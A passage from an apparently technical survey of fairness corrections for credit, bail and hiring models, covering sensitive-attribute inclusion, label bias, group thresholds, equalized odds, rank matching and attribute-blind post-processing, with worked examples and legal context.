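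The Bank result deserves little weight. Only 150 customers fall outside the 25–65 age range. Each test set contains about 45 of them, of whom about 13 accepted the deposit, so a few customers can change that group's error rates a lot. Repeating the random split 30 times reduces the noise from any one split, but every split draws on the same 150 customers.

The COMPAS result is more surprising, because including race without a correction had the opposite effect in Yang and Dobbie's example, raising the gap in average risk from 0.35 to 0.60. Both findings can be right, because Haeri and Zweig measured yes-or-no predictions, and a gap in average scores doesn't determine how many people in each group score above the cut-off. Including s can therefore widen or narrow the gaps, so a developer has to measure the effect for each data set and criterion.

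Haeri and Zweig propose testing the data in advance to see whether each input has the same distribution in both groups and whether the outcome is equally hard to predict in both. They found the fewest differences in the Bank data, where including s didn't help. But results from only three data sets are weak evidence that these tests can predict when including s will help. In a large data set, such tests can also detect differences too small to matter.

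### Ease of correction

The strongest argument for including s is that the averaging correction requires f(x, s), which a model trained without s can't supply. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued more broadly in 2018 that "the strategy of blinding the algorithm to race inadvertently detracts from fairness" (quoted in Yang and Dobbie). On this view, a developer should first predict as well as possible and then pursue fairness in the decisions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

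A developer can also use the sensitive attribute to prepare the inputs and then train the forest without it. Johndrow and Lum did this with the Broward County records in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017). They first trained a forest on age, sex, adult offences and three counts of juvenile charges, but not race. The forest still rated a large share of African American defendants as high-risk, and its scores were distributed very differently for each race.

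They then transformed the inputs as follows:

1. Find where each person's value ranks within their own racial group. Someone might have more prior offences than 80% of that group.
2. Replace the value with the one that has the same rank in the whole population. That person now gets the number of offences that exceeds 80% of all defendants.
3. Where many people share the same value, such as zero juvenile charges, choose their ranks at random within the range that the value covers. Repeat the procedure and average the resulting predictions, so that no one's score depends on a single draw.
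4. Adjust the inputs one after another, ranking each person among people of the same race with similar values on the inputs already adjusted.

The last step prevents a forest from identifying race through a combination of inputs that look harmless individually. In a simulation, adjusting each input separately narrowed the difference between the groups' predictions, and adjusting them in sequence removed it. This method is more thorough than subtracting group averages, which leaves differences in the shape of the distributions, but it takes more work. Johndrow and Lum built a separate statistical model for each input, checked how well each fitted, and advised against automating the process.

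After the adjustment, a newly trained forest produced almost the same distribution of scores for each race. Its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. The commercial COMPAS score had an AUC of 0.70 on these data, although it uses a long questionnaire.

| Share flagged as high-risk among people with no rearrest | African American | White | Hispanic |
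|---|---|---|---|
| Race deleted | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| Inputs adjusted for race | 18% | 22% | 19% |

The adjustment brought the false positive rates closer together, but it nearly doubled the rate for white defendants. Whether that is fair depends on whether arrests accurately reflect offending. Johndrow and Lum cite research on drug offences to argue that police arrest African Americans more often for the same conduct. Because no one knows the true rates of reoffending, they treat all races as equally likely to reoffend. A court that considered rearrest a fair measure would conclude instead that the method wrongly flags more white defendants to equalise the scores.

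This experiment shows that a correction that uses race can remove nearly all of the gap in scores with little loss of accuracy. The forest never had race as an input, so the experiment doesn't show that it should. Unlike averaging over s, the method also requires the race of every new defendant. The most direct test would be to train one forest with s and another without it, then apply the same correction to both, but none of these experiments does this.

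### When the record is biased

Including s is dangerous if the developer never corrects the model. A company might train with race to make its model fairer, then use the raw scores because they match its records better. In the bail example, that would leave Black defendants worse off than if the developer had deleted race. A forest trained with s can also reproduce biased records more closely. If loan officers wrongly recorded some payments from group L as late, s would help the forest predict those false entries.

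Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when an additional input does this kind of harm. Their main example is a person's neighbourhood, but the mathematics applies equally to race. Consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little influence on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested in future. A model trained on arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the person's score, when a model of actual crime should lower it.

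Their theorem gives a simple rule for a model that is linear in the new input. Let r be the covariance of that input with the recorded outcome, given the other inputs, let t be its covariance with the true outcome, and let v be its remaining variance. Adding the input changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

(r² − 2rt) / v.

If r is positive, the input helps only when t is more than half of r. Suppose that, other things equal, one group's recorded default rate is 10 points higher than the other's, but its true rate is only 4 points higher. Including group membership then makes predictions of true default worse, even though the groups do differ in the direction the model learned. When r and t have opposite signs, including the input always makes predictions worse. When the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, r equals t and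 additional information helps, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in a supplement.

This result counts against using s in the final score. It doesn't rule out training with s and averaging it out afterwards. One can check this in the model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use for illustration, in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and set the other three links in the model to 0.4, as they do. The mean squared errors on actual behaviour are then

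- 1.00 if the model predicts the average for everyone
- 0.98 if it uses past arrests alone
- 1.14 if it uses past arrests and neighbourhood
- 0.98 if it trains on both and then averages out neighbourhood.

The model trained on all the features does worse than no model at all, but averaging corrects nearly all of the problem. Some of it remains because the model still learns the effect of past arrests from future arrests.

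Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had no record of actual crimes, so they simulated them. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. It made predictions worse when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer can't determine from the data alone which assumption to make.

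Their medical example has a better measure of the true outcome. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted medical costs, but white patients tend to incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model of future costs on 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending, and another on the 128 inputs that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model identified more of these patients and selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. It left out past spending as well as demographic data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out race. The researchers also used a public version of the data, with artificial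 values that imitate the real ones.

### Wrong and missing group labels

Averaging over s removes less of the proxy effect when the group labels are inaccurate. Suppose the loan files give the wrong group for a random fifth of borrowers. The default rates of the two labelled groups move closer together, and education again picks up part of the difference. After averaging over the faulty labels, the predictions are 0.469 for low education and 0.134 for high education, a difference of 33.5 points. The difference would be 30 points with correct labels and 35 if s were deleted, so 3.5 of the five points of proxy effect remain, although a developer who looked only at the procedure would believe that all five had been removed.

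Broad categories cause a similar problem. The Broward County records sort people into African American, Caucasian, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. If police treat two communities within one of these categories differently, averaging over the category can't remove the difference, and address or age can still act as a proxy for it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst has to accept both the categories and someone else's decisions about who belongs in each. Finer categories would help, but they would leave fewer people in each group and make the forest's estimates for the smallest groups unreliable.

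### What the law allows

US law is strictest about using s at prediction time. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders from considering race or sex when they assess an applicant, though it allows limited uses of age. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or setting different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A correction that subtracts a different amount for each group would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

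Training with s and then averaging it out is less clearly unlawful. Yang and Dobbie argue that it respects equal protection, which applies to governments, because nobody's score depends on their own race, but in 2020 they knew of no precedent. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions has made any official use of race riskier.

Lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, but Regulation B makes exceptions for mortgage monitoring and for lenders testing their own compliance. Federal pressure to audit has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The order did not repeal the employment statute, so workers can still sue under it.

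The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, with some exceptions. Haeri and Zweig called for a further exception where fairness requires such data. The AI Act of 2024 introduced a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. They may process these data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they apply safeguards and later delete the data. This exception could cover audits and averaging over ethnicity, but not using ethnicity as an ordinary input to a score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems.

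Sex and age fall outside the data-protection ban, but equality law still limits their use. For example, insurers in the EU have had to charge men and women the same premiums since December 2012, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

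## Adjusting thresholds and scores separately for each group

A lender that wants particular approval or error rates can set them directly by keeping the forest's scores and using a different rule for each group to turn scores into decisions. US law largely forbids such rules in lending and hiring, but researchers still treat them as the baseline for post-hoc correction, and many newer methods are designed to improve on them.

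### One threshold per group

Suppose groups A and B are equally large and the forest's scores are accurate probabilities of repayment. The scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The lender can reach demographic parity by moving either group's threshold or both.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | A approved | B approved | Correct decisions |
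|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 71.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 68.75% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 68.75% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Moving both thresholds a little costs half as much as moving one of them a long way. Refusing someone with a score of 0.51 is almost as good a bet as approving them, but the cost grows with distance from 0.5. The cheapest solution balances the two shifts:

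size of A × (A's threshold − 0.5) = size of B × (0.5 − B's threshold).

If A were three times as large as B, the best thresholds would be 0.55 and 0.35, so the smaller group's threshold moves further.

Every row below the first has lower accuracy, for a reason that applies beyond this example. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if a score means the same probability in every group, the same threshold minimises errors in every group. That threshold depends only on how harmful each kind of error is. Separate thresholds can improve accuracy only when the scores misstate the probabilities for some group, for example when the forest's scores for B are too low.

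*Reject-option classification*, which Faisal Kamiran and colleagues proposed in 2012, in effect also sets a separate threshold for each group. It changes only decisions near the original threshold, on the assumption that bias is most likely to have changed the outcome in doubtful cases. The lender picks a number θ between 0.5 and 1 and treats scores between 1 − θ and θ as doubtful. It then approves all doubtful applicants from the group with the lower repayment rate and refuses all those from the other group. With θ = 0.6, the thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, as in the last row of the table. The method therefore finds the thresholds with the smallest loss when the groups are equally large, but generally not otherwise.

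A toy data set in *Post-processing Algorithms* has six citizens and four noncitizens. With a threshold of 0.5, the model selects all six citizens and one noncitizen. With θ = 0.7, it selects four citizens and three noncitizens, so the selection rate falls from 100% to 67% for citizens and rises from 25% to 75% for noncitizens. The number of correct decisions falls from nine to seven. Choosing θ = 0.7 amounts to treating a wrongful refusal of a noncitizen as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as a wrongful acceptance, and that ratio is easier to debate than a value of θ.

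Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity itself. A lender can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which can easily happen if the lender has little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Hardt and his co-authors propose equalized odds and equal opportunity instead, and give a way to achieve them after training.

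### ROC curves and equalized odds

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the error rates that a score makes possible. To draw it for one group, the lender tries every threshold and plots the resulting false positive rate on the horizontal axis and true positive rate on the vertical axis. A threshold that refuses everyone gives the point (0, 0), and one that approves everyone gives (1, 1). The curve of a useless score follows the diagonal between these points, since the score approves repayers and defaulters equally often. The better the score, the further the curve rises above the diagonal.

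Suppose the forest predicts better for group A than for group B:

| Threshold | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the graph. Separate thresholds can achieve this only where the two curves meet, which here is only at the ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone. No threshold gives B a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8, because the forest's predictions for B aren't accurate enough. The lender can instead meet the requirement by making its decisions about A worse.

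It does so with chance. For a random third of A, the lender ignores the score and approves each person with probability 0.2. For the other two thirds, it applies the moderate threshold. The rates for A are then

true positive rate: ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6

false positive rate: ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.2,

which are the rates for B. In general, choosing at random between two rules gives a point on the straight line between their points, so randomising lets the lender reach everything below a group's curve and above the diagonal. The region that lies below every group's curve contains all the ways to satisfy equalized odds, and its upper edge is set by whichever group the forest predicts worst at that point.

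Hardt and colleagues randomise between two thresholds for a group. Applicants above both always get the loan, applicants below both never do, and those in between get it with a fixed probability. If a vendor supplies only yes-or-no predictions, the lender can still randomly reverse some of them. In the example, the lender would refuse about 27% of the members of A whom the forest approves and approve about 7% of those whom the forest refuses. Finding the best probabilities for two groups is a linear program with four unknowns, which a computer solves instantly.

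The lender needs records of scores, groups and outcomes to set the rule. These should preferably be held-out data, because a forest's scores are more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Once the rule is set, the lender needs only each applicant's score and group.

### The loss to the better-predicted group

Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default. Under equalized odds, 20 creditworthy members of A then lose their loans. Nobody in B gains a loan, and the lender loses 20 good customers. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many people would find it hard to defend to the 20 applicants who lost their loans.

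Hardt and colleagues reply that, without the constraint, a lender has little incentive to work out which members of a small, poorly predicted group are good risks, and its poor predictions harm those people. Equalized odds reduces the lender's profit until it predicts well for everyone, which gives it a reason to collect better data on B. They also advise using the correction only when investing in better inputs is no longer an option. Their argument is strongest for a lender that builds its own models. A lender that bought its forest can't improve it, and in the meantime the 20 refused applicants in A are harmed along with the lender.

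Equalizing error rates can also change applicants' incentives. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide how to behave knowing that an algorithm will judge them. Good behaviour raises a person's chance of approval from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so the reward for it is the difference between the two rates multiplied by what approval is worth. If a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, becoming a good risk is worth up to $600 of effort in A before the correction and $400 after it, while in B it is worth $400 throughout. Equalized odds gives both groups the same incentive by weakening A's, so some members of A may stop making the effort. The model doesn't apply to things people can't change, such as a past criminal record.

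Penn and Patty show that an institution could make the groups behave alike by changing what approval is worth to each. This would remove the conflict between equalizing error rates and making approval equally predictive of repayment in each group, which arises when the groups repay at different rates. But if good behaviour is systematically harder for one group, approval would have to be worth more to one group than to the other. A bank that did this by offering better loan terms to one race would be replacing one kind of unequal treatment with another.

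A more practical option is to relax the fairness requirement. Equal opportunity drops the condition on false positives, so each group can stay on its own ROC curve and the lender doesn't need to randomise. The lender can also accept a small difference between the groups in both rates. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which allowing a difference of 0.05 makes randomising unnecessary, as it does here. The table shows the most accurate way to satisfy each rule, assuming the ROC curves are straight between the thresholds given above.

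| Rule | A: repayers approved | A: defaulters approved | B: repayers approved | B: defaulters approved | Correct decisions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 300 |
| Equalized odds | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 280 |
| Equalized odds within 0.05 | 65 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 290 |
| Equal opportunity | 80 | 20 | 80 | 44 | 296 |

Equal opportunity changes nothing for group A. In group B, it approves 20 more applicants who repay and 24 more who default. Those 24 may be worse off, since a default damages a borrower's credit record, but no creditworthy applicant is harmed.

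Real credit scores show a similar pattern. Hardt and colleagues applied the rules to 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within about two years. They assumed a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default, which means a wrong approval costs about 4.6 times as much as a wrong refusal.

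| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian ones. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers. Equalized odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy and made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race. The percentages depend heavily on the assumed lender, because default on any account was far more common than default on a particular new loan, which Hardt and colleagues put at about 2% for borrowers at the usual cut-off.

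These rules don't take into account why the scores differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which the scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution. In the first, the forest combines a person's financial record with a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, it uses only wealth, which fully determines the chance of repayment but differs between the groups. Because the joint distribution is the same, equalized odds requires the same correction in both cases, and the lender can't tell from error rates which case applies. The correction removes racial profiling in the first case but makes the lender favour the poorer group at equal wealth in the second.

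### Matching ranks

Adjusting thresholds corrects decisions, but sometimes the prediction itself matters, as when an employer uses it to set a salary or a bank uses it to set an interest rate. Rank matching, also called quantile matching, makes the whole distribution of predictions the same in every group. Johndrow and Lum applied the same operation to a forest's inputs, and it works equally well on the output of a finished model.

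Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, give the formula for the corrected prediction:

g(x, s) = Σₛ′ pₛ′ Qₛ′(Fₛ(f(x, s))).

Here f(x, s) is the base model's prediction, Fₛ turns it into the person's rank within their own group, Qₛ′ finds the prediction at that rank in group s′, and pₛ′ is that group's share of the population. Suppose 30% of a firm's staff are women, and a model predicts a salary of $40,000 for one of them, which is higher than its predictions for 80% of the women. The man at the same rank among the men has a predicted salary of $50,000. The adjusted prediction for both is 0.3 × 40,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = $47,000. Her prediction rises by $7,000 and his falls by $3,000, but the firm has seven men for every three women, so its total predicted payroll doesn't change.

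The formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The squared *Wasserstein-2 distance* between two groups' predictions is the smallest average squared distance that predictions must move to make one distribution match the other. For single numbers, keeping everyone in rank order achieves this minimum. The formula moves every group's predictions to the *barycenter*, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from all the groups, weighted by their size. Chzhen and colleagues prove that if the base model is as accurate as possible and its predictions vary continuously, no predictor with identical distributions in all groups has a smaller mean squared error than the one this formula gives.

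Tree-based models complicate this because everyone in the same leaf gets the same prediction, which leaves ties in the ranking. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction. The effect is not always tiny. In the loan example with 1,000 borrowers, the model gives only two predicted default rates in each group, 0.5 and 0.2 in L and 0.4 and 0.1 in H. After rank matching there are three possible rates:

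| | Rate of 0.155 | Rate of 0.32 | Rate of 0.455 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, high education | 100% | – | – |
| H, high education | 27% | 73% | – |
| L, low education | – | 59% | 41% |
| H, low education | – | – | 100% |

Each predicted default rate is now equally common in both groups, so the lender achieves demographic parity at any cut-off, which the substantive correction did not. But two highly educated members of H with identical files can receive predicted rates of 0.155 and 0.32 purely by chance. A forest with hundreds of deep trees produces far fewer ties, so chance plays a smaller role.

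The correction needs records with group labels but no outcomes, which helps a lender that has many applications on file but few completed loans. It also comes with a guarantee about the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of two groups that fall below it. For any base model, this distance is on average at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of records from the smaller group. The limit is 0.06 for 10,000 records and 0.19 for 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for a small minority, although the method often does much better.

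### Levelling up in criminal justice

Rank matching usually moves both groups towards a compromise. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, argue that the target for court risk scores should be the better-treated group. They set out to forecast arrests for violent crime after release, using a random sample of 300,000 offenders at arraignment, the first court hearing after an arrest, in a large American metropolitan area.

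They trained boosted trees on white offenders only. Then they used optimal transport to adjust the inputs of Black offenders, not their scores, so that the two groups' inputs had nearly the same joint distribution. In their illustration, an 18-year-old Black offender with three robbery arrests, the first at 14, might get the record of a 20-year-old white offender with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. The trees then score the adjusted record. They fit another regression to past cases to predict the adjustment for new ones.

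White offenders get the same forecasts as they would if there were no Black offenders in the system, and Black offenders as a class get better ones. Berk and colleagues call this a Pareto improvement at the level of the two classes, meaning that it helps one and harms neither. They think it is more likely to be politically accepted than a correction that takes something from both classes, and they report a substantial improvement in fairness.

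The claim holds only if one considers the offenders alone. If some of the difference in recorded violence is real, the adjusted forecasts will be too low for some people whom judges then release, and the error harms their victims. Berk and colleagues note that most victims of the recent rise in American shootings were Black. They also give up calibration, so a forecast of 30% no longer has to come true 30% of the time. They do this because arrest records reflect how police treat Black people now, and no data show who would be arrested if police treated everyone alike. For the same reason, they aim for equal forecasts instead of equal error rates, which they think cannot be checked without those missing outcomes.

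### Correcting afterwards or training for fairness

Hardt and colleagues prove that, in one ideal case, a correction made after training is no worse than one built into training. In this case, the score is the true probability of repayment given everything in the applicant's file, including the group. The most accurate rule that meets a fairness criterion then needs only the score and the group, provided the criterion depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups.

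Any fair rule that uses an applicant's whole file can be replaced by an equally accurate fair rule that uses only the score and the group. The new rule applies the old one to the file of a random person with the same score and group as the applicant. Because the score already contains everything the file reveals about repayment, this swap changes neither the error rates nor the accuracy.

The ideal score takes the sensitive attribute as an input, which is another reason to train with it. A second theorem bounds the extra loss from using a real score instead of the ideal one. This loss is at most 2√2 (about 2.8) times the largest gap between the distributions of the two scores among people in the same group with the same outcome. A gap of 0.05 would allow an extra loss of 0.14, so the bound is too loose to offer much practical reassurance for ordinary models.

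*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly adjusting a model after training can perform outside the ideal case. In a version of the paper's example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 90% of them, and payment history alone for 80%. A model that gives only yes-or-no answers and aims for the fewest errors will follow group membership and ignore payment history. Because its output then contains only the applicant's group, the only way to adjust it to satisfy equalized odds is to treat everyone alike, which is right half the time. A rule based on payment history would have satisfied equalized odds without adjustment and been right 80% of the time.

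The failure disappears if the model returns probabilities. For people with a good payment history, the probability of repayment is 0.97 in the favoured group and 0.31 in the other. For people with a bad one, it is 0.69 and 0.03. A threshold of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other therefore approves exactly the people with good histories. A lender should insist on the forest's scores, since a vendor's yes-or-no answers may lack the information the correction needs.

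Woodworth and colleagues also prove that the correction can fail even when it uses scores, if the model is too simple to use both inputs, such as a linear model limited to one of them. A tree with a single split would have the same problem, but a forest of deep trees is much less restricted. They conclude that developers generally need to consider fairness during training. Their own method does so, then applies a post-hoc correction because training on a finite sample leaves some discrimination. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier directly is computationally intractable, so training for fairness also requires approximations.

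Experiments are needed to tell whether such cases matter in practice, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. Chzhen and colleagues, for example, compared rank matching on random forests with a training-time method by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues. Each cell gives the mean squared error, followed by the largest difference between groups at any cut-off.

| Prediction | Forest alone | Trained for fairness | Rank matching |
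|---|---|---|---|
| Local crime rates | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.033 / 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.064 / 0.02 |
| Young people's grades | 0.055 / 0.55 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 0.070 / 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades | 3.59 / 0.45 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 4.18 / 0.02 |
| University grades | 1.31 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

Rank matching is fairer but less accurate than the training-time method in every row. These results don't show which method is better, because the two reach different levels of fairness.

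Cruz and Hardt identify two common mistakes in comparisons between post-hoc threshold adjustment and other fairness methods. Researchers often require the post-hoc method to equalise error rates exactly while allowing their own method some slack. They also start from different base models, so a new method may do better only because its underlying scores are better. For the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any amount of slack. For the second, they invented *unprocessing*, in which they take a model trained for fairness and choose group thresholds for accuracy alone, to estimate how accurate its scores would be without the constraint.

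They then compared random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, alone and combined with five fairness methods that work before or during training, for 20 combinations in all. They trained each combination 50 times with different settings. The data came from five US census tasks, such as predicting income or employment, with 600,000 to 2.3 million records each, and from a medical survey with about 49,000. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with two, which made 11 scenarios and 11,000 models in total.

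In each scenario, the researchers picked the model with the most accurate scores on validation data, ignoring fairness, and corrected it with group thresholds. On separate test data, the corrected model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The correction took seconds once the scores were available, while two of the training-time methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

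This is strong evidence that group thresholds waste little accuracy when the scores are good, but it doesn't quite show that developers should train for accuracy alone. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores after unprocessing came from boosted trees combined with a fairness method, and a random forest never came first. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the fairness methods' extra computing time may have helped, or that fairness constraints sometimes make a model generalise better.

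The results also leave out some common situations. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, and only on tables of data. Results on the medical survey, the smallest data set, had wide margins of error. Cruz and Hardt warn that scores from small samples may be too far from the ideal for the theory to hold, and a bank with a few thousand loans would have this problem. The winning model also needs each person's race when it makes a decision.

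Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, call post-hoc correction "in general suboptimal" compared with adapting the model during training. Their method builds rank matching into boosting. It fits each new tree to reduce the prediction error plus a penalty, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' predictions. The penalty moves each person's prediction towards the prediction at the same rank in the other group, and the developer sets its strength.

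They compared the method with post-hoc rank matching on the same kind of boosted trees. The combined score below is weighted 75% for predictive performance and 25% for fairness, and higher is better. The figures after ± show the spread across five test runs.

| Task | Combined score: OT-FairBoost | Combined score: rank matching | Remaining gap: OT-FairBoost | Remaining gap: rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
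| Income, by sex | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 80.7 ± 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 89.7 ± 0.9 | 89.1 ± 0.6 | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| Income, several ethnic groups | 81.2 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Job advertisements, by gender | 28.03 ± 0.22 | 27.90 ± 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.99 |

The new method has the higher combined score every time, but three of the four leads are smaller than the spread between runs. In those three cases rank matching also left a smaller fairness gap, so which method is better depends on how much weight fairness gets. With equal weights, the two income models in the first row would tie at about 87.1. On the job advertisements, the fairness-trained model ranked cases better than unconstrained boosted trees, with an AUC of 82.0% against 79.4%. That suggests its underlying scores were better. Group thresholds or rank matching could have used those scores too, but Shilova and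 colleagues didn't unprocess their models to test this.

The result for several ethnic groups is more convincing because the training-time method was both more accurate and fairer there. For equalized odds, the paper reports that its method clearly outperformed other training-time methods, but it includes no comparison with a post-hoc method, even though group thresholds are the obvious choice. So the experiments support the claim for one task out of five, and they don't overturn the much larger comparison by Cruz and Hardt.

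Regardless of small differences in the reported results, OT-FairBoost has the advantage of using the sensitive attribute only during training, whereas group thresholds and rank matching require each new applicant's group.

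## Corrections that do not need group membership at prediction time

A lender often doesn't know a new applicant's group, and it usually isn't allowed to ask about race. It may still have group labels for a sample of past applicants, for example from a test of its own compliance. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) calls this setting attribute-blind, as opposed to attribute-aware, where the sensitive attribute s is available for every prediction.

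In most solutions, the lender fits a small second model that takes the base model's score and the applicant's ordinary inputs and returns a corrected score or decision. The lender uses group labels only during fitting, to measure how large a gap between groups remains.

If the vendor trained on s and lets customers set its value, the lender can average over s as described earlier and needs no second model. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) uses a version of this correction that weights both values of s equally.

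### Estimating the group

In the earlier threshold example, two equally large groups have scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. Thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B approve half of each group. Suppose the lender doesn't know which group applicants belong to, only where they live, and that 80% of A lives in the north and 80% of B in the south.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, propose a method called LinearPost. For demographic parity, it gives each applicant a weighted average of two group thresholds:

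applicant's threshold = P(A | x) × t_A + P(B | x) × t_B.

Here x is all the ordinary inputs, and P(A | x) is the estimated probability that someone with those inputs belongs to A. In the example, the best values are t_A = 0.78 and t_B = 0.22. They are further apart than 0.6 and 0.4 because averaging them brings the resulting thresholds closer together. An applicant with a middling score faces a threshold of 0.67 in the north and 0.33 in the south.

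| What the lender knows besides the score | Most accurate rule that approves half of each group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B | 70% |
| District | 0.67 in the north, 0.33 in the south | 67.8% |
| Nothing | Approve scores of 0.1–0.2, 0.5–0.8 and 0.9–1 | 62.5% |

Without any correction, 71.25% of decisions are correct. The last rule is the best available, even though it is absurd as lending policy. Only members of A score above 0.8 and only members of B score below 0.2, so only those scores reveal an applicant's group. The lender therefore has to refuse some of its best applicants and approve some of its worst.

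In full, LinearPost works as follows:

1. Using the labelled sample, train a model that predicts the group. For equalized odds, it must predict group and outcome jointly, because the error rates depend on both.
2. Preferably, calibrate that model, so that 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of belonging to A really do.
3. On a set of applications, which need no labels, solve a linear program for the thresholds that minimise expected errors while keeping the gap between groups within a chosen limit.
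4. Add a tiny random number to each score to break ties.

Step 3 treats the estimated group probabilities as correct, so a vague estimate lowers accuracy, as the table shows, and an overconfident one can leave a gap between the groups. Suppose the lender counts everyone in the north as A and everyone in the south as B. The program then equalises approval between districts, with thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44. The gap calculated from these estimates is zero, but the lender actually approves 58% of A and 42% of B.

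Xian and Zhao prove that an imperfect group estimate is enough for exact fairness if it is calibrated at every combination of score and estimate. Without that calibration, enforcing a small permitted gap can add many errors. Their upper limit on the additional errors grows with ε/(δ + ε), where ε is the error in the group estimate and δ is the permitted gap. For ε = 0.05, that fraction is a third when δ is 0.10 and five sixths when δ is 0.01.

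The tests used income, reoffending and occupation data, with up to 1.66 million records. The method gave the best trade-off among post-hoc methods in most cases. Methods that intervene during training were sometimes more accurate but usually couldn't reach the smallest gaps. Calibrating the group estimate often helped, though not on every data set. The base models included boosted trees and neural networks but no random forests.

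### Bias scores

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the decisions instead of the thresholds. They ask which decisions the lender should reverse to close the gap with the fewest errors. If p is the estimated probability of repayment, an approved applicant's bias score is

[P(A | x) / P(A) − P(B | x) / P(B)] / |2p − 1|.

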